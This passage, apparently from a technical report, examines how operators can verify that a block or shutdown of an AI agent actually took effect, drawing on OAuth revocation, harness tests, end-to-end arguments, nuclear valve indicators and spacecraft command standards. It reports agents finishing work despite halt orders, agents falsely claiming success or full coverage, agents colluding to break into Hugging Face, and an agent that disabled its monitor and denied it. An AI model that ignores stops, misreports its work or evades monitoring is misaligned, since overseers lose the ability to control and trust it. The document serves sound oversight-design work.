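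To stop the script as well, the operator can revoke the agent's credentials. The account system marks them as revoked, issues no new tokens and reports success. A token that the script already holds may still work, depending on how the mail service checks tokens. Under OAuth, a common standard for giving programs access to accounts, a token may contain its own expiry time and a digital signature. The mail service can then verify the token without contacting the account system. This is fast, but the revocation may not reach the mail service.

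RFC 7009, the standard for revoking OAuth tokens, describes this problem. Revoking such tokens immediately requires extra communication between the account system and the service, and the standard suggests short lifetimes as an alternative. Microsoft's documentation gives a default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes. The script needs about 33 minutes to send its 200 emails, so it could send them all with a token it obtained just before the block. Microsoft can also notify some services when an administrator disables an account, but its documentation allows for delays of up to 15 minutes, which is enough time to send 90 emails.

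A network block can leave a similar gap. In Amazon's cloud, firewall rules called security groups control traffic to and from a virtual machine, and the firewall tracks open connections. According to Amazon's documentation, removing a rule does not immediately interrupt these tracked connections. To cut them immediately, Amazon suggests a different filter that examines each packet without regard to earlier traffic. In Kubernetes, the network plugin determines whether a new policy closes existing connections.

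If the refund script sends all its emails over one open connection, it may keep working after the firewall has changed. If a colleague tests the block by opening a new connection, the firewall will refuse it, and the colleague may wrongly conclude that the agent is offline.

### The command that was already running

The most direct way to stop the script is to end its process (the running program). When an operator presses Stop, the harness should tell the operating system to end the command and any programs the command started, then report what finished and what did not.

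In a test of Joshi's harness, a tool was running a 30-second command when, after four seconds, a simulated keyboard interrupt signalled the harness to stop. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made the change it was meant to make. The harness waited for it to finish and exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, which by convention means success. The same thing happened in all three runs.

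The stop ended the agent's loop, so the harness made no further requests to the model, but it did not terminate the command. The false report came from the harness itself, so a more honest model would not fix it. This differs from the better-known problem of models wrongly claiming to have finished a task.

A timeout failed in the same way. In a test run only once, Joshi gave a command a three-second limit. The harness reported a timeout, but the command continued running, completed its side effect and kept the agent's turn open for 45 seconds.

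A crash produced a better result than an orderly stop. When Joshi killed the harness four seconds into a 30-second command, the command stopped too in all three runs. After a restart, the harness sent the model a message saying that the outcome was unknown and that it should check before trying again. But a crash is no substitute for a proper stop, because Joshi saw commands in other harnesses survive one. In 15 of 88 runs of Crewroom, at least one process started by a tool was still running one second after the harness had exited.

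These are small tests of one private program in its non-interactive mode, and its builder designed and scored them, so they don't show how common the fault is in other programs. They do show that the fault can remain after careful development. Joshi had already written scripted tests for stops at each phase of the agent's work, and the real interrupt still exposed the problem.

It also matters in everyday use because people often stop agents. In about three weeks of logs from one person's use of the harness, Joshi counted 320 completed turns and 40 that the person had stopped.

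Joshi suggests ending the whole process group, including any programs the command has started, but this loses partial work. Killing the refund script after 80 emails would protect the other 120 customers, but if the script writes its list of recipients only at the end, the operator would have to find out from the mail service which customers had been emailed.

### Helper agents, scheduled jobs and outside services

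A helper agent runs its own loop and may have its own process and credentials. The harness should pass the stop on to every helper it has started and tell the operator how each one ended. This works only if the harness has a complete list of its helpers and can reach them all. Joshi warns that even then, a command a helper has already started may keep running after the stop.

Agents can also work together without appearing on any such list. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared store of software components, which they should have been able to read but not change. About 700 of them went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Shutting down one agent would presumably have done little, since hundreds of others were pursuing the same goal. *The Law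 of Stop* notes that the channel between the agents was another place to halt them, although its list of six sites omits it.

The nightly job raises a different problem because it is not running when the operator clicks, so there is no process to kill. A scheduler, the program that starts jobs at set times, will run it at midnight unless the block also disables the job or the job checks for blocks when it starts. The new run may begin with a fresh conversation that has no record of the stop. Joshi lists two related faults for developers to guard against. An agent may schedule a later run with broader permissions than its own. A note that the harness saved for resuming work after a crash may also remain after a deliberate stop, so that a restart resumes the work the operator ended.

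The mail service comes last. It queues each message and replies that it has accepted it, but this reply does not confirm that the message has reached the customer. If the operator then revokes the agent's access, the service may refuse new messages but still deliver the queued ones, because it accepted them while the agent had permission. To stop them, the operator has to cancel them at the mail service, if the service allows this.

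An outside service can also block an agent on its own, without knowing who runs the agent or whether its harness works. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. However, a block of this kind protects only the service that imposes it.

### Five ways a block can fail

These failures fall into five classes, which differ in what the operator should do next.

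| Failure | What happens | Example | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delivered | The order does not reach any component that could carry it out. | The browser loses its connection as the operator clicks Block. | Send the order again, by another route if necessary. |
| Delivered but not enforced | A component receives the order, but nothing prevents the action. | Kubernetes stores a network policy, but no plugin applies it. | Use a control that can prevent the action. Repeating the order will not help. |
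| Enforced too late | The block takes effect after the agent has already acted. | The script's token expires after the last refund email has gone out. | Find out what the agent did in the meantime and correct it. |
| Enforced in part | The block stops some of the activity but not all of it. | The harness makes no new requests to the model, but a running command continues. | Look for other processes, tools, credentials and helpers. |
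| Later undone | The block works until something reverses it. | A restart resumes work that the operator had stopped. | Restore the block and find out what removed it. |

A single block command can fail in several of these ways. In the refund example, the gateway may refuse new requests while the script keeps sending emails on its old token, so the block is only partly enforced at first. Once the token expires, the script can no longer send, but enforcement came too late for the customers who received an email in between.

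These failures can look the same from the outside. Yue's messages to OpenClaw may never have reached the model, or the model may have read them and continued. In both cases, she would have seen emails disappearing while she typed. A log of when the harness passed each message to the model would show which happened.

A block that is later reversed is probably the easiest failure to miss, because a check made soon after the click would correctly find that the block worked. For example, an operator might confirm at five o'clock that the agent cannot send email. If a nightly job then starts at midnight with its own credential, the agent can send email again and the five o'clock result is out of date.

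## Evidence that a block took effect

After blocking the refund agent, the operator can ask the agent whether it has stopped, wait for a reply from the control service, look up the agent's permissions, watch the mail service for new messages, or try to send a message with the agent's credentials. A result is stronger evidence if it would be unlikely to occur had the block failed. An agent that ignored the order might still reply "stopped", but a mail service is much less likely to refuse a test message from an account that can still send.

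The table ranks the five kinds from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | The model wrote a message about stopping. | Almost nothing | The model may write the same message while the agent's work continues. |
| An acknowledgement | A component received or accepted the order. | One reply | The component, or a later one, may fail to carry out the order. |
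| A read-back of settings | An enforcement point holds the right rule. | One request and permission to read the settings | Nothing may be applying the rule. |
| An independent observation | An outside observer found no activity in a given place and period. | Access to other systems, and time | The agent may be idle, or active somewhere else. |
| A probe (a harmless attempt at the forbidden action) | One route refused one action at one moment. | Careful design, use of the agent's credentials and some risk if the block has failed | Another route may be open, or the refusal may have an unrelated cause. |

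The order is a rule of thumb. Watching the right mailbox is better evidence than probing the wrong one.

### The agent's own statement

An agent that has completely stopped cannot send a message, so "I have stopped" means at most that the agent is about to stop, and it may not mean even that. In Munirathinam's trials, some agents finished the job despite the halt order, then acknowledged the order in their final message.

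Most research on agents' reports concerns ordinary tasks rather than blocks. It measures how often agents claim to have done work they have not done, which is at least a related failure.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' closing messages with the actual results. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. At the end of each task, a program checks whether the simulated system is in the required state, whatever the agent has told the customer. Across 9,876 recorded runs from eight model families, the agents failed 1,730 tasks. Advani uses the term "false success" for failures in which the agent claimed success, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. This happened in 616 of the failures, or 36%.

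Models varied widely in how often they claimed success after failing. GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen reasons at length before answering, but it tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

False success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the phone company tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check them, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only the phone company tasks allowed such checks, and they produced just 15 cases.

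A structured status field was no more reliable than a written message. In AppWorld, a second benchmark, coding agents carry out tasks in personal apps, such as sending payments, and finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, and the agent had recorded "success" in 76% of them. Advani left out runs with no recorded status and two agent designs that always recorded "success" when they finished, so the 76% is not a rate for the whole benchmark. The models were also fairly old, such as GPT-4o.

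Reports from newer models still overstate the work done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on tedious but possible jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems or a set of mathematical proofs for errors. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could take in, and the prompt asked the agent to report what it had covered. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

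By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, with rates ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Most of the misleading reviews explicitly claimed full coverage, and the others did not mention the unopened files. Reviews that wrongly claimed to be complete missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for reviews that opened every file.

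Smyth and colleagues also tested six of the models with helper agents either required or forbidden. Requiring helpers led to more complete reviews, but when a review was incomplete, the main agent failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. So an agent's statement that its helpers have stopped probably deserves no more trust than its statement about itself.

These rates are likely to be higher than in typical use, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports from conversations that developers had chosen to make public, compared each with the records of its session, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

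False reports often cited checks that had passed. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent sent off a software fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed for the previous version, but the new one had not started. In another, an agent cut a checking tool's output down to a line showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found an error. An agent could make the same mistake about a block by citing a real refusal that came from a different account.

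Agents can also be wrong about safety controls. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied removing a monitor, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Using a second model as a judge

A company might try to catch false reports by having a second language model read the record of the agent's work. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the customer-service runs. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%, and the best judge scored 64%.

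The judges relied largely on the agent's wording. They rated a run as more complete if it contained phrases such as "has been processed", whether or not the task had succeeded. As a result, they were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success. Hiding the closing message from the judge gave the best score, and giving the same judge the full task requirements did no better. In AppWorld, where there is no closing message, the judges seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success, even if the agent had only read data.

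A much simpler program, trained to recognize patterns of words in successful and failed runs, did better than the judges. Reviewing the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge, though half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the program and the judges in about 20% to 25% of cases.

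A more recent judge has done better on other material. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports from their sample and the records of the work, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of the claims the human annotators had marked as unfaithful. With guidance based on common types of false report, it found 87%, and the annotators agreed with 91% of its flags. The two studies used different tasks and different judges, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

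Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it works. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on this activity to predict when an agent's final report would overstate what it had done. The classifier was modestly better than the best language-model judge. When its warnings prompted agents to review their own work, false completion reports fell by 41% on average. The experiments used three small open models. A company that rents a commercial model usually can't see its internal activity, so it would need the provider's help to use this method.

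Even a perfect judge of agents' reports could miss a block that failed. An agent can truthfully report that it ordered its refund script to stop, and a record of its work can show that it sent the order, but the script may still be running.

### Acknowledgements and the end-to-end argument

An acknowledgement from the control service or the harness is usually better evidence than a statement from the model, because an ordinary program sends it only after completing a particular step. But it is evidence only of that step, so "accepted" from the control service gives no information about the gateway, the script or the mail service.

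*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes the general form of this problem, using the example of copying a file from computer A to computer B. A program reads the file from A's disk and passes it to the network, which carries it to B in packets. A program on B then writes the file to B's disk. Errors can occur at any point. A's disk may return incorrect data, a program may garble the file while copying it, the network may lose a packet, or either computer may crash partway through.

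Saltzer and colleagues recommend a check at the end rather than safeguards at each step. Computer B reads the new copy back from its own disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that will almost certainly change if the contents change. It sends this number to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, A sends the file again. This check is necessary even if the network is perfect, because the network is only one possible source of error.

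An incident at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows what can happen when only part of a data path is checked. The network checked data every time it moved from one gateway computer to the next, and programmers assumed that this made the whole path reliable. But nothing checked the data inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Many of an operating system's source files passed through that gateway repeatedly, and it corrupted some of them. The owners had to compare the files with old printouts by hand.

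The "end-to-end argument" is that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends. In the refund example, the mail service is at the far end because it sends the emails. The control service, the harness and the gateway could all acknowledge the block correctly while the script sends its emails by another route.

Saltzer and colleagues also apply the argument to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, notified senders whenever it delivered a message. This was never very helpful to applications, because delivery didn't show that the receiving computer had acted on the message, and many things could go wrong before it did. The useful acknowledgement is "I did it" or "I didn't", and only the target application can send it.

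The acknowledgement that a block took effect should come from the component that prevents the action. If the block command goes to the agent itself, its acknowledgement is only another statement by the agent.

Saltzer and colleagues see some use in checks along the way, because catching errors early on an unreliable network avoids having to resend whole files. Intermediate acknowledgements can also help an operator find out why a block failed. If a test shows that the agent can still send email, and the harness acknowledged the block but the gateway did not, the operator knows where to start looking.

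### The two generals problem

Any acknowledgement has to travel over a connection that might lose it. Acknowledging the acknowledgement would not solve this, as the two generals problem shows.

*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* describes two generals camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks, so neither will attack unless sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

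General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn". A does not know whether it arrived, so A will not attack without a reply. General B receives the message and replies. B does not know whether the reply arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it, so B needs a reply to the reply, and so on.

To prove that no number of messages is enough, suppose that some plan works, and choose one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message cannot know whether it arrives, so they must attack either way. Because the plan guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general must also attack either way. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needs the fewest. A plan with no messages cannot work either, because B would never learn of the attack.

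The computer scientist Jim Gray formalized the coordinated attack problem in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

A dashboard operator has an easier task than the generals because the operator needs to know that the agent has stopped, but the agent does not need to know that the operator knows. If the mail service refuses a test message and the refusal reaches the dashboard, the operator has useful evidence that the block took effect, and nobody has to acknowledge the refusal.

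No exchange of messages can guarantee that the operator will receive a reply confirming the block. If no reply comes, the order may have been lost, or the block may have worked and the reply been lost. The operator can't tell which from the dashboard. Sending the order again is sensible, because blocking an agent twice does no harm, but the second order can go unanswered too. Until a reply arrives, the operator doesn't know whether the block took effect.

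A system can reduce its dependence on replies by making permission expire by default. If the agent needs a new token every few minutes, refusing to issue more will eventually stop it from using the service, even if the order to revoke the current token never arrives.

The two generals' problem applies in full when two systems must change at exactly the same moment, such as when a replacement agent must take over just as the blocked one stops. In practice, the designer can accept a short gap and start the replacement only after receiving confirmation that the first agent has stopped. If that confirmation is lost, neither agent runs.

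### Reading back the settings

The dashboard reads back a setting by requesting the current rules from the component that should apply them and comparing them with the operator's order. This detects faults that an acknowledgement can miss, such as a rule that was saved under the wrong agent's name or that a colleague has since removed. A read-back uses few enough resources that the dashboard can repeat it every minute.

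To check whether a block took effect, the dashboard needs to read the rule at the enforcement point, such as the tool gateway or the account system. The control service's copy shows only that the service still has the order.

Even a correct setting may have no effect, as with a Kubernetes network policy that no plugin enforces. Another rule can also override a block. If the operator removes the agent's own permission to send email, the agent may still have that permission through a group.

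In Saltzer and colleagues' example, reading back the file is a very strong check because the user wanted a correct copy on B's disk. An agent's operator wants the emails to stop, and a stored rule is only a means to that end, so reading back the rule is a weaker check.

### Observation from outside the agent

An observer outside the agent can check whether the blocked activity is still happening. The operating system can list the programs still running, and the mail service can show whether new messages are leaving the agent's account. This evidence comes from the systems where the block should take effect, and it can also reveal activity that nobody thought to block.

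The main weakness of silence as evidence is that an agent can be quiet for other reasons. The refund script sends an email every ten seconds, so if it is silent for a minute, about six expected emails did not go out. That is good evidence that the script has stopped, provided the mail service's log is up to date. A minute of silence from the nightly job is not evidence that it has stopped, because it would not have sent anything until midnight. If an agent acts rarely, an observer may have to wait a long time before silence is good evidence.

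*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes more systematic observation. The paper is about testing AI systems before release, when testers may relax some safeguards to see what an agent does, but much of the design would also suit agents in everyday use.

The design separates stopping an agent from checking that it has stopped. A shutdown controller uses a record of all the work each agent has started, including helpers and scheduled tasks, to cancel the work, turn off the schedules and revoke access. An independent verifier then looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, including anything that could restart the work later. The verifier records what it checked, what evidence it found and which questions remain open.

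Neither the agents nor the software that performs the shutdown can change the verifier's criteria or records. The verifier can be a simple, conventional tool even when the agents are very capable, because checking whether a program is running is much easier than doing that program's work.

The order of the shutdown steps can also matter. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a new task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent would trigger that task, so the controller has to disable the task first. When the danger is urgent, Lu recommends stopping the agent immediately and verifying afterwards.

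Independent verification takes extra time and sometimes extra staff, and a good result applies only to the conditions the verifier checked. Verification also cannot undo what the agent has already done to other organizations. Lu presents the verifier as a design and reports no experiments with it, so its success rate is unknown.

If a helper agent is missing from the record of work, the shutdown controller will not stop it, and a verifier that uses the same record will not look for it. The verifier would be more likely to find the helper if it started from other sources, such as a list of every program on the machine and every account that can send the company's email.

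### Probes

A probe can test a block without waiting for the agent to act. For example, a checking program can send a test message with the refund agent's credentials. If the mail service refuses it, that is direct evidence that this route was blocked at that moment.

A probe that tests whether a block took effect has to closely resemble the agent's own actions, using the same token and open connection as the agent's script. A test from a separate account with fewer permissions would be less informative.

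The mail service may also refuse the test message for reasons unrelated to the block, such as a misspelled address or an account that has reached its daily limit. One way to rule these out is to run the same probe before the block. If the message goes through then but not afterwards, the block is the likely reason. The error message may help too, since "permission revoked" is stronger evidence than "try again later".

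Probes carry some risk, because a probe carries out the blocked action if the block has failed. A test email can safely go to the operator's own address. Deleting a database or paying a supplier is harder to test harmlessly, so for these actions the operator may have to rely on settings and observation. The checking program also needs access to the agent's credentials, which gives an attacker one more place to steal them from.

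Nuclear facilities use a similar method. The US Department of Energy's *Checking Remote Position Indicators* (1993) accepts some functional tests as independent proof that valves are in the right positions. If a system delivers its full flow of water, the valves along the way must be open, whatever the control panel lights show. The guidance also warns that some tests leave out components or use them differently from normal operation. For example, a pump test that circulates water in a loop may not involve all the valves that the water would pass through in an emergency.

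A probe tests one route thoroughly, so it works well alongside an outside observation, which may reveal a route that nobody tested.

### Sensors that failed

The light at Three Mile Island was misleading because it wasn't connected to the valve's moving parts. Indicators that are connected to the moving parts can also fail, as one did at Salem in August 1983. NRC's *Events Involving Undetected Unavailability of the Turbine Driven AFW Train* (1984) describes this case and four similar ones.

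The pump ran on steam and supplied emergency water to the steam generators. On August 3, workers apparently left its steam valve in the "tripped" position after maintenance, so the pump could not start. A light in the control room should have shown this, but it did not work because its limit switch, which the valve presses when it reaches a certain position, was out of adjustment. There was no separate light to show that the valve was ready for use.

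Nobody noticed the problem for eight days, until the water in a steam generator fell too low on August 11 and the pump failed to start. The plant's rules allowed it to operate without this pump for no more than three days. The NRC considered the safety significance minor because the electric pumps still worked.

Another case, at the Ginna plant in New York in December 1983, shows that two indicators can't confirm each other if they depend on the same switch. A contractor working nearby had apparently knocked the steam valve into its tripped position, but insulation debris kept the valve from moving far enough to operate its limit switch. That switch controlled both the red "open" light and the green "closed" light in the control room. The red light stayed on, and the unlit green light seemed to confirm that the valve was open. An operator discovered the problem by looking at the valve during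 a routine walk through the plant.

After these events, Salem began checking its valve by eye every day, and another of the plants did so once per shift. This fits the DOE's advice to verify a valve's position at the valve itself unless radiation or another hazard prevents it. The DOE notes that some faults in remote indicators have gone undetected for a significant time.

A code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers now requires US nuclear plants to have someone observe each remotely indicated valve locally at least once every two years to confirm that the indicator is accurate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC also requires supplementary evidence, such as a flow meter reading, under 10 CFR 50.55a(b)(3)(xi).

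The supplementary evidence is useful because even a person standing beside the valve may not see the disk inside that blocks the flow. A stem moves the disk, and if the two separate, the stem can be in the closed position while water still flows past the disk. The NRC accepts an alternative approach for valves in which this separation is unlikely.

Similarly, an agent's permissions can differ from what it is actually able to do, which is a reason to also check whether email can still go out.

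### Faults that affect the block and its check together

A second check helps less if one fault can defeat both checks. The NRC's *Instrument Failure Causes Opening of PORV and Block Valve* (Information Notice 80-12, 1980) describes such a fault at the Haddam Neck plant in Connecticut. The plant had a relief valve and a block valve on the same line, the arrangement that had let operators at Three Mile Island stop their leak. Both valves normally stayed closed, so one could stick open without releasing water.

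On August 13, 1979, a small light source failed inside the instrument that controlled the pressure. The failure acted as a false high-pressure signal, so the control system opened both valves. The pressure fell from 2,000 to 1,950 pounds per square inch before the operator overrode the signal and closed the valves. In February 1980, another false signal opened both valves again.

The two valves were separate equipment, and each may have been reliable, but the same instrument controlled both. This was a common-cause failure of two barriers. A block and the check meant to confirm it can also fail together if they depend on the same component.

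Suppose the company's registry lists the refund agent under the wrong email account. When the operator clicks Block, the control service disables the listed account. The dashboard then sends a probe from that account, the mail service refuses it, and the dashboard shows "verified". Every component has worked correctly, but the agent is still sending refunds from its real account. Repeating the probe would give the same result. To find the mistake, the check would have to get the agent's account from a source other than the registry, such as the sender's address on a recent refund email.

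The verifier can also share more ordinary faults with the harness or gateway. If the verifier runs on the same server as the harness, one crash can stop both. If the verifier and the gateway read their rules from one database, an error in the database can make a missing rule look correct.

### How much a passed check is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate what share of the blocks that pass a check have actually failed. The calculation requires knowing how often blocks fail, how often the check passes a working block, and how often it passes a failed one. Few companies are likely to have measured these rates, so the numbers here are illustrative.

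Suppose 2% of blocks fail. The check passes 99% of working blocks, and it mistakenly passes 5% of failed ones. The probability that a block has failed, given that it passed, is then

(0.05 × 0.02) ÷ (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.00103

or about 1 in 970. Without the check, the operator would have to assume a failure rate of 1 in 50, so the check is very useful.

Now suppose that a fifth of the failures also prevent the check from detecting them, as the wrong account in the registry would. The check passes all of these failed blocks, and it still passes 5% of the other failures. A count of 100,000 blocks shows the difference most clearly.

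| | No shared faults | A fifth of failures also blind the check |
|---|---|---|
| Working blocks that pass | 97,020 | 97,020 |
| Failed blocks that pass | 100 | 480 |
| Share of passed blocks that have failed | About 1 in 970 | About 1 in 200 |

In the second column, 400 of the 480 undetected failures come from shared faults. A better version of the same check would hardly help, because even if it caught all the other failures, about 1 in 240 of the blocks that passed would still have failed. Removing the shared faults would bring the figure back to 1 in 970 without any other improvement to the check.

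By the same calculation, an agent's own statement adds little evidence. Suppose agents report that they have stopped after 99% of working blocks and 80% of failed ones. The 80% figure is borrowed from the share of incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues found misleading, and the true figure for blocks could be quite different. About 1 in 62 of the agents that say they have stopped would then still be able to act, only slightly better than the 1 in 50 that the operator would assume without asking.

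The result also depends on how often blocks fail. If an agent is looking for ways around its restrictions, the failure rate might be 20% instead of 2%. With no shared faults, about 1 in 80 blocks that passed the original check would then have failed. An operator dealing with such an agent therefore has reason to want a second, independent check before treating the block as verified.

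## Turning evidence into a displayed state

The dashboard has to convert acknowledgements, read-backs, observations and probes into one label that an operator can read quickly. The rule for choosing the label must also cover replies that arrive late, contradict each other or never come. A state machine can express this rule by listing the possible states of a block and the events that move the block between them.

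### Six states and the events that change them

| State | What leads to it | What the dashboard does next |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | An operator or an automatic rule orders the block. | Starts the acknowledgement and verification timers and begins checking. |
| Acknowledged | An enforcement point replies that it has accepted the order. | Cancels the acknowledgement timer and keeps checking. |
| Verified | A check made after the order shows that the block works. | Starts the expiry timer and schedules the next check. |
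| Failed | An enforcement point rejects the order, the agent can still act when the verification timer runs out, or a later check finds that it can act again. | Alerts the operator and orders a stronger stop. |
| Stale | The expiry timer runs out before another check passes. | Repeats the check immediately. |
| Unknown | The verification timer runs out with no usable result, or a change such as a restart makes the earlier evidence irrelevant. | Sends the order again and tries another kind of check. |

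The label reads "commanded" or "acknowledged" only while the checks still have time to return a result. If that time runs out without a result, the label changes to "unknown".

If no acknowledgement arrives within a set time, which might be 10 seconds, the dashboard sends the order again and does not change the label. A lost acknowledgement should not delay the checks, because a block can go straight from commanded to verified.

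The verification timer might run for 60 seconds after the order, depending on how long a successful block normally takes. If a script holds a token that stays valid for an hour, a 60-second timer will correctly report a failure every time, because the script can still send email.

The expiry timer starts when the checking program gathers the evidence. A later check that passes restarts it.

A bad result does not always mean that the block has failed. The operability standard for European spacecraft, ECSS (2025), forbids automatic fault protection from acting on a single sample of a reading, and suggests redundant readings or consecutive samples instead. For agents, this caution suits a check that lists running programs, since a listed program may have been closing when the check ran. It suits a probe less well, because if a test email arrives after the block was verified, that one result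 is enough to show that the agent's credentials can send email.

Unblocking should have its own button. ECSS requires each command to have the same action throughout a mission, which rules out toggle commands. With a combined pause and resume button, an operator who is unsure whether the first click registered might click again and restart the agent. The standard also requires a positive acknowledgement for a command whose effect is already in place, so that repeating a command does not look like an error.

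### When verification fails

If a pause in the harness fails, the dashboard could end the agent's processes, then revoke its credentials, then disconnect its server. Each step is more disruptive than the one before. Ending a process loses partial work, and disconnecting a server may stop other agents that share it. The company therefore has to decide beforehand which steps the dashboard may take without human approval.

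The decision is harder when the state is unknown, because the block may have worked. Repeating the order is probably enough for an agent that can only read public web pages. For one that can make payments, a minute without an answer might justify revoking its access.

A stronger stop should avoid the components that may have caused the first one to fail. For mission-critical commands, ECSS requires a backup command whose onboard route shares no points with the original's. Controllers must also be able to send essential commands, such as a processor reset, without involving the onboard software. An agent dashboard could likewise contact the account system directly instead of going through the harness that has just failed.

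The stronger stop goes through the same states, beginning with "commanded". If "commanded" replaced "failed", the red warning would disappear just because the dashboard had issued another order. The failure should stay on the screen until a check verifies the stronger stop. The label might then read "Stopped by revoking access. Pause failed.", so the operator knows that the pause needs repair. The staff at Salem did not learn for four days that their breakers needed repair.

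### How spacecraft controllers confirm commands

Spacecraft controllers cannot inspect their equipment, so their standards for confirming commands are detailed. The packet utilization standard, ECSS (2016), which covers messages between a spacecraft and the ground, divides confirmation into acceptance, start of execution, progress and completion. Each command carries four flags that tell the spacecraft which successes to report. The spacecraft reports failures regardless of the flags. If controllers turn off the success reports, they receive no report whether a command worked or never arrived.

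Before sending a completion report, the spacecraft checks the command's post-conditions, which are tests that engineers have defined for it. According to a note in the standard, even a successful report means only that these checks passed and "does not necessarily mean that the request execution is successful". The draft revision, ECSS (2024), keeps the note unchanged. A command may also have no post-conditions. A "block complete" message would have the same problem if the harness tested only whether it had saved the rule.

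The operability standard compensates for this by requiring evidence besides the command reports. Controllers must be able to determine a spacecraft's condition without knowing which commands it has received. Status readings must measure conditions directly instead of inferring them from secondary effects, and each mission-critical function must have two independent measurements.

ECSS also covers commands that can interfere with their own confirmation. If a command affects the equipment that sends readings to the ground, its effect must appear in a separate high-priority channel. Similarly, a network block on an agent's server may also cut off a monitor on that server. The dashboard then needs evidence from outside the server, such as the mail service's log.

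Two of the standard's rules about readings would prevent common software mistakes. First, each reading must give a complete value, not the change since the last one. A dashboard that receives only messages such as "helper stopped" will have the wrong count after missing one. A full list of running helpers corrects the error. Second, the spacecraft must remember important events that happen between readings. For an agent, this could be a count of all emails sent since the block, which would include any sent between two checks.

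XTCE is a file format for describing a spacecraft's commands and readings. It names eight stages for a command, starting with transfer to the ground network, continuing through stages such as "received", "accepted" and "queued", and ending with "complete" or "failed". Yamcs, an open-source mission control program, can attach a check called a verifier to each stage. In Yamcs' *Command Verification*, each verifier has a time limit and, if the equipment needs time to react, a delay before checking starts.

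According to Yamcs' *CommandVerification Sheet*, a verifier can end in success, failure or a timeout. A verifier that waits for a reply packet can only succeed or time out, because a missing packet does not show that the command failed. On the dashboard, a timeout corresponds to "unknown" rather than "failed".

By default, Yamcs starts each verifier's time window when the previous verifier ends, which would be risky for blocks. If the previous verifier timed out, the next one also times out "without checking anything", so a lost acknowledgement would cancel the check of whether the block took effect. Engineers can avoid this by measuring the window from the moment they release the command.

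According to a comment in Yamcs' *Class CommandVerifier*, XTCE specifies little beyond each verifier returning true or false, so Yamcs lets engineers choose what each outcome does. A command stays unacknowledged indefinitely if it has no verifier that can complete it, and Yamcs provides a tool for finding such commands.

The quality of the evidence depends on the check engineers choose. In an example from Yamcs, a reboot command counts as complete if the onboard computer's last command status reads "OK" within five seconds. That status is closer to an acknowledgement than to a verified state. An uptime of only a few seconds would be better evidence that the computer had rebooted.

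### Desired and observed state in Kubernetes

For many of the objects it manages, Kubernetes records both the state someone wants (the "spec") and the state it has observed (the "status"). If an agent is running as three copies and an administrator changes the desired number to zero, the spec immediately shows zero while the status still shows three. A program called a controller detects the difference and orders the copies to stop, and the number in the status falls as the machines report that the copies have stopped.

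The controller keeps comparing the two descriptions after the copies have stopped. If a fourth copy appears an hour later, the controller removes it. A dashboard that worked this way could restore a block that something had undone. It would also need to record each repair, because otherwise a fault that recurs every hour could go unnoticed.

Kubernetes can also show which order a status refers to. Each change to the spec raises a generation number, and many controllers record the last generation they processed. If the spec is at generation 8 and the status is at generation 7, the status describes an earlier order. Numbering blocks this way would stop a dashboard from counting yesterday's test as evidence for today's block. By itself, the number is only an acknowledgement that the controller has processed the order.

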